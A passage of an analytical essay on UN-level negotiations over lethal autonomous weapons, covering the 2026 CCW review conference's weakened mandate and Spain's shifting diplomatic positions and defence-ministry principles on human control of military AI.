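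This is close to the functional approach. The description requires neither full autonomy nor software that learns. It excludes a homing missile fired at a chosen ship. It would seem to include a loitering munition that hunts radars by a fixed rule, provided the munition can kill, because nobody decides beforehand which radar it will hit or when. Governments that had insisted for years that no such weapons existed accepted this description, although it appears to fit some already in service.

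States may have accepted the broad description because little depended on it. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, Portugal's delegate told the group that it was not negotiating a treaty or developing new law, and so could be more flexible. France made a similar point. A state can accept a broad description in a list of elements but oppose the same words when a prohibition depends on them, so debate over the definition might reopen if the parties start drafting binding rules.

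The obligations were weaker than the description of the weapons. The report calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the kinds of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and the ability for crews to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, which puts Meza Rivas's argument in legal form. ThePrint reported in March that the draft required "context appropriate human judgment and control". According to the chair, the final version still requires control and human judgement, but Russia told the parties a week later that each state should decide the forms and methods of control for itself.

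The chair had dropped one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", the word treaties use to express a duty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the loss because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. At the September preparatory meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The ICRC noted that a ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but was dropped from the report. Morales (2026) reported the outcome in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, an article for the Spanish newspaper Público, under a headline about the UN defining the weapons but diluting control over them.

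### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with rival plans for the group's next task. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding instrument, which governments could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification, and said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a protocol within a year. A third proposal, for a protocol by 2028, attracted most of the support. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots published its own mid-week count under the title *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

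| Plan | Product | Due | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal for a protocol by 2028 | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a Lex International newsletter article written in open support of a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the conference never adopted one. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of the 2028 proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument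 or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night, the states that wanted a treaty made several concessions. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument without that presumption. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

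Løvold reports hallway talk that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The final document does not name the states that held up the agenda or explain why they did, so the attribution relies on accounts from people who followed the talks. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that lists the United States among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes both Russia and the United States as reluctant.

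日本時事新聞 confirms from the adopted final document on the UN disarmament office's website that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate". The group must write an instrument that sets out the principles and requirements of IHL for these weapons and how states should apply them, again without prejudging the instrument's nature. It must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

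This is some progress, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so any state that refused to negotiate in 2026 can also block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028.

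The definition played little part in that final night. By then governments had a shared description of the weapons, which the parties endorsed at the conference, but they still could not agree to negotiate. Meza Rivas had hoped that a common understanding would prepare the way for rules, and Jiménez-Segovia had blamed the lack of one for the deadlock. Both seem to have overrated its importance. For Russia at least, the obstacle was any binding limit, as it had already made clear in its 2017 paper.

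### Another forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with the mine and cluster-munition treaties. Meza Rivas warns that a treaty made outside the UN might not include the states with the greatest stake in developing autonomous weapons.

On 29 October, three weeks before the review conference, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote supports him, because it suggests that several of the countries most likely to build these weapons would probably stay out of any treaty the majority wrote without them. The mine ban also shows what can happen to a treaty without the major powers, since some European members have recently withdrawn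 from it over threats from Russia.

But the CCW cannot guarantee that the military powers will take part either. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and in May 2026 the one on blinding lasers had 111 parties out of the convention's 128. Consensus gives the military powers a veto over the text without obliging them to accept the result. Meza Rivas's warning is a good reason to keep them in the talks for as long as their positions are shifting, but a weaker reason to wait for them indefinitely, because a treaty among willing states would at least bind its own members.

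He also does not mention a route between the two, a treaty negotiated under the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons this way, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. So far the Assembly has tried to push the CCW forward without replacing it. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes an earlier resolution in which the Assembly asked the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation".

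Martín Ibáñez was more pessimistic in 2017, when she thought the talks might never reach consensus without a catastrophe. Taken literally, her forecast failed in September 2026, when all the delegations accepted a substantive report although no single disaster had forced them to. If she meant consensus on binding rules, her forecast has held for nine years. Governments adopted the blinding-laser protocol before any large-scale use of the weapons, which is a reason to doubt her general point. However, no major power depended on blinding lasers, whereas several already have weapons that select their own targets.

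## What Spain's diplomats have said, and how it compares

Spain supports international rules on autonomous weapons, and since September 2025 it has said it is ready to negotiate them within the CCW. It made its clearest call for a legally binding instrument in a joint text with Latin American governments. In its own statements, it refers to "regulation" or "an instrument" and leaves the legal form open.

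### From Santo Domingo to New York

In March 2023 the leaders of 22 countries met in Santo Domingo for the Ibero-American summit, which brings together Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra. The United Nations reproduces their communiqué on autonomous weapons in its 2024 report. The leaders recognised the need to promote a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They considered meaningful human control essential to keep war from becoming more dehumanised, and proposed pursuing recommendations in the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

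The leaders acknowledged that they were echoing a communiqué from a conference of Latin American and Caribbean governments held the month before. The text therefore probably reflects what those governments wanted more than Spain's priorities. Several of those governments had gone further in July 2022, when they and others proposed a draft sixth protocol to the CCW. Spain is not on Argentina's list of the sponsors.

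The 2024 report also has an entry from Spain alone, dated 23 May, the day before the 22 countries submitted the Santo Domingo text. In less than a page, Spain fully endorses the GGE's guiding principles and says that, with "other like-minded countries", it favours a two-tier approach. It doesn't say which weapons it would ban or whether a ban would need a new treaty. It also doesn't name the like-minded countries or cite a joint paper, so the entry doesn't show whether Spain helped write a 2022 European working paper on the same approach.

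Governments use the term "two-tier" for different policies. In the same UN report, Germany asks for a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and supports a new CCW protocol. The United States also calls its proposal two-tier, but holds that IHL already contains the prohibitions and restrictions. Six allies, including Britain, Japan and Poland, joined that proposal. Egypt would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate all other military uses of AI. Spain's one sentence on the subject is compatible with any of these policies.

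Six months later, Spain was hardly more specific. Spain's *Documento de trabajo* (2024), a paper for the annual meeting of CCW parties, devotes one of its nine paragraphs mainly to autonomous weapons. That paragraph encourages the parties to deepen their understanding, within the convention, of the implications of using these weapons, while "moving towards international regulation".

The foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, was vaguer still when he addressed the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body for negotiating arms treaties, on 26 February 2025. According to Spain's *Intervención Sr. Ministro Segmento Alto Nivel Conferencia de Desarme* (2025), he said that Spain had taken an active part in the GGE and was following efforts to understand the responsible use of AI under international law. He did not mention an instrument, a ban or negotiations on autonomous weapons, although in the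 same speech he called for negotiations to ban the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons.

Spain went further that September when it signed Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). The 39 signatories, all CCW parties, considered the chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument and were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". They welcomed the draft's two-tier structure and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". France, Germany and Italy also signed, so Spain was not moving ahead of its largest EU partners. By 12 November the group had grown to 46 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

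On 14 October 2025 Spain's deputy permanent representative in New York addressed the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In *Intervención de la Embajadora Representante Permanente Adjunta*, Jiménez de la Hoz (2025) praised the GGE's progress towards the "fundamental objective" of drawing up an international instrument to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. This goal was firmer than the one the minister had given in February. But regulating use is narrower than also regulating design, production or transfer, and an international instrument need not be a treaty.

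| Date | Occasion | On whose behalf | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ibero-American summit | 22 countries | Legally binding instrument |
| May 2024 | UN Secretary-General's report | Spain | Two-tier approach |
| November 2024 | Meeting of CCW parties | Spain | "International regulation" |
| February 2025 | Conference on Disarmament | Spain | Understanding of responsible use |
| September 2025 | GGE session | 39 parties and 3 observers | Negotiations in the CCW on an instrument |
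| October 2025 | First Committee | Spain | Instrument regulating use |

A 2025 article in the magazine Telos says that Spain seeks a preventive ban. That overstates the official position, since none of these six texts uses the phrase. The two-tier approach does include bans, and a ban on a weapon that no army has yet would be preventive. But Spain also wants regulations, which make sense only if armies may keep some autonomous weapons.

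### Votes and the review conference

Spain's votes in the General Assembly are harder to establish. It was not among the listed sponsors of the October 2025 draft that became resolution 80/57, and whether it joined them later is unconfirmed. Stop Killer Robots counted 156 states in favour of the draft, but that total does not show how Spain voted. Spain was probably in favour, because that September it had declared itself ready for negotiations, which went further than the resolution.

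Five states voted against the committee's October 2026 call for negotiations, and Spain was not one of them. Spain may have abstained or missed the vote, but either would have been hard to reconcile with the statement it had signed the year before.

Spain's position at the November 2026 review conference also has to be inferred. According to the UN transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, Brazil said it had recently spoken for 47 states that wanted to use the GGE's results as a basis for negotiations in the CCW. Spain had signed the previous year's statement and may well have signed this one. During the conference, observers told the Spanish news agency EFE that 98 countries had expressed support for a treaty (EFE's report in ABC Color, *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado*, 2026). Given its record, Spain was probably one of them, but the total alone does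 not confirm this.

The conference told the GGE to "elaborate" an instrument but did not decide the instrument's legal status. Qué!'s *La ONU se queda sin ley para los robots asesinos* (2026) presented this to Spanish readers as an agreement only to talk. The outcome fell short of the negotiations that Spain had said it was ready for. But it nearly matches what Spain, speaking only for itself, had asked for in October 2025, when its diplomat gave the goal as the "elaboración" of an instrument. The similar wording is probably a coincidence of diplomatic language, but Spain's request was loose enough to be met by a mandate that disappointed treaty supporters.

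### The defence ministry's rules for AI

Spain has described human responsibility in most detail in *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, its April 2025 submission under General Assembly resolution 79/239. The submission covers military AI in general and does not mention autonomous weapons by name. It sets out seven principles from the defence ministry's 2023 AI strategy: legality, human responsibility and accountability, intelligibility and traceability, reliability and transparency, governability, mitigation of bias, and privacy. The ministry aligned them with NATO's AI strategy, and all except privacy correspond to the principles that Spain attributes to NATO.

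The principle of human responsibility requires "clear human supervision" of any AI system, when engineers develop it and when the armed forces use it, so that someone can be held to account. Operators must understand a system's limits and be able to intervene when it behaves unexpectedly. The principle of governability also requires that they be able to disconnect or deactivate it.

The ministry would test each system outside the environment it was trained in, and under load and stress. It also wants a clear record of what people did alongside the AI. For a loitering munition, this would mean trying the recognition software on unfamiliar towns and recording who set the search area. The tests might catch the software mistaking a farmer's irrigation pipes for rocket launchers before anyone is killed.

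The submission is less clear about which decisions people must make themselves. Spain first says it will not delegate "the final decision" to machines, and then that it will not delegate critical decisions "exclusively" to AI. The second promise is weaker because it would allow a machine to choose the target as long as a person had some part in the decision.

Even the first promise depends on what counts as the final decision. If it means choosing each target, a munition that picks out a truck after launch would break the promise. So would an air defence system in automatic mode, which Spain already had by 2015. If it means ordering the launch or switching on the system, the promise would allow both weapons and exclude very little.

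Spain may intend different standards for a missile battery and a munition over a town, which would be sensible, but the submission does not say so. It also says the ministry is "working to ensure" effective human control over critical decisions. A guide to good practice and some of the rules for applying the principles were still being prepared.

### The summit in Spain

Spain also offered to host the next summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), an intergovernmental meeting previously held in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Spain had endorsed the Hague "call to action" and the Seoul plan of action. Albares announced the summit for September 2025, but in mid-October Spain was still describing it as a future event. It took place in A Coruña in February 2026.

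Of the 85 countries at the REAIM summit in Spain, 35 endorsed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, according to Particle.news' *35 Nations Back Military AI Principles at REAIM Spain Summit*. The declaration emphasises human responsibility and control over AI-enabled weapons and decisions to use force. Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine supported it, while the United States and China declined. Spain very probably signed, since it was the host and wanted to take the pledge into UN forums, but Particle.news does not list it among its examples.

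The United States stayed out of the declaration in Spain even though the text was non-binding. Nine months later, Washington argued in Geneva for a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The two texts differ in scope, so the refusal doesn't prove that the American proposal was insincere, but it does show that removing legal obligations is not always enough to bring in a major military power.

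### New rules or existing law

Spain's position is closest to that of Martín Ibáñez, who thought existing law left gaps but some uses of autonomous weapons could be lawful. The two-tier approach suits that view better than either a total ban or no new rules. Spain has not taken up the moratorium that the Murcia lawyers considered in 2013. In October 2025 its diplomats described their goal as regulating use, which also leaves out the design stage, where Martín Ibáñez most wanted limits. The defence ministry does apply its principles from design onwards, but Spain sets these rules for itself and can change them unilaterally.

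In November 2024 Spain was still encouraging governments to deepen their understanding of the weapons, much as Meza Rivas had advised in 2018. The signatories of the September 2025 joint statement instead thought that governments could resolve most of their differences before the GGE's mandate ended and should deal with the rest during negotiations. This was closer to the view of Jiménez-Segovia, who had warned against letting the search for a definition delay the law.

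### What human control requires

The ministry's principles overlap heavily with the elements of control that Martín Ibáñez took from Roff and Moyes. Both call for predictable technology, informed operators, a chance to intervene and people who answer for the result. Spain's terminology is less consistent. It has endorsed "meaningful human control" with the Ibero-American countries and "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with Brazil's group, while the ministry mostly writes of "supervision", which a person can exercise without having enough time or information to control the weapon.

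The ministry is more optimistic about accountability than Martín Ibáñez. It treats supervision and a clear record as the way to guarantee that someone is responsible. That does not answer her objection that a lawful weapon can fail without anyone being at fault, as the munition that killed the farmer did.

### Whether to stay in the CCW

Spain and Meza Rivas both prefer the CCW as the forum. Spain's November 2024 paper and the September 2025 joint statement both specify it, and only the Ibero-American communiqué allows for others. But Spain does not object in principle to treaties made elsewhere. In his February 2025 speech, Albares called for more states to join the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, both of which were negotiated outside the CCW.

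In the same speech he accused Russia of "abusing the consensus rule" to stop EU members and other countries from becoming observers at the Conference on Disarmament. The CCW also works by consensus, so Russia can similarly block rules on autonomous weapons. Spain therefore knew the risk when it chose to negotiate there, and presumably accepted it for the reason Meza Rivas gives, that rules would achieve less if the main military powers didn't join them.

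Some governments have looked for a way around a veto without leaving the convention. At the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Palestine proposed a dedicated conference under Article 8 of the CCW if the review conference refused a mandate to negotiate, and Panama wanted to explore the same article, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on an additional protocol. Such a conference would fit Spain's commitment to negotiate "within the CCW", but there is no sign that Spain has backed the idea.

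### Agreement without evidence of influence

None of the Spanish statements and submissions discussed here cites an IEEE paper or author, and there is no evidence that any IEEE author helped draft them. Meza Rivas attended the GGE, but represented only his university. The papers could in principle have influenced Spanish policy, since they came first, and the ministry that publishes them also wrote the AI principles.

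The lack of citations is weak evidence that the papers had no influence, because diplomats rarely credit academic papers in speeches. But in its April 2025 submission, Spain names other sources as its models, namely NATO's AI strategy and the texts of the earlier REAIM summits. The papers' ideas about human control came from Heyns, Roff and Moyes, and Horowitz and Scharre, whose work was already circulating among delegates in Geneva. Spanish officials could have met the same ideas there without reading a Documento de Opinión.
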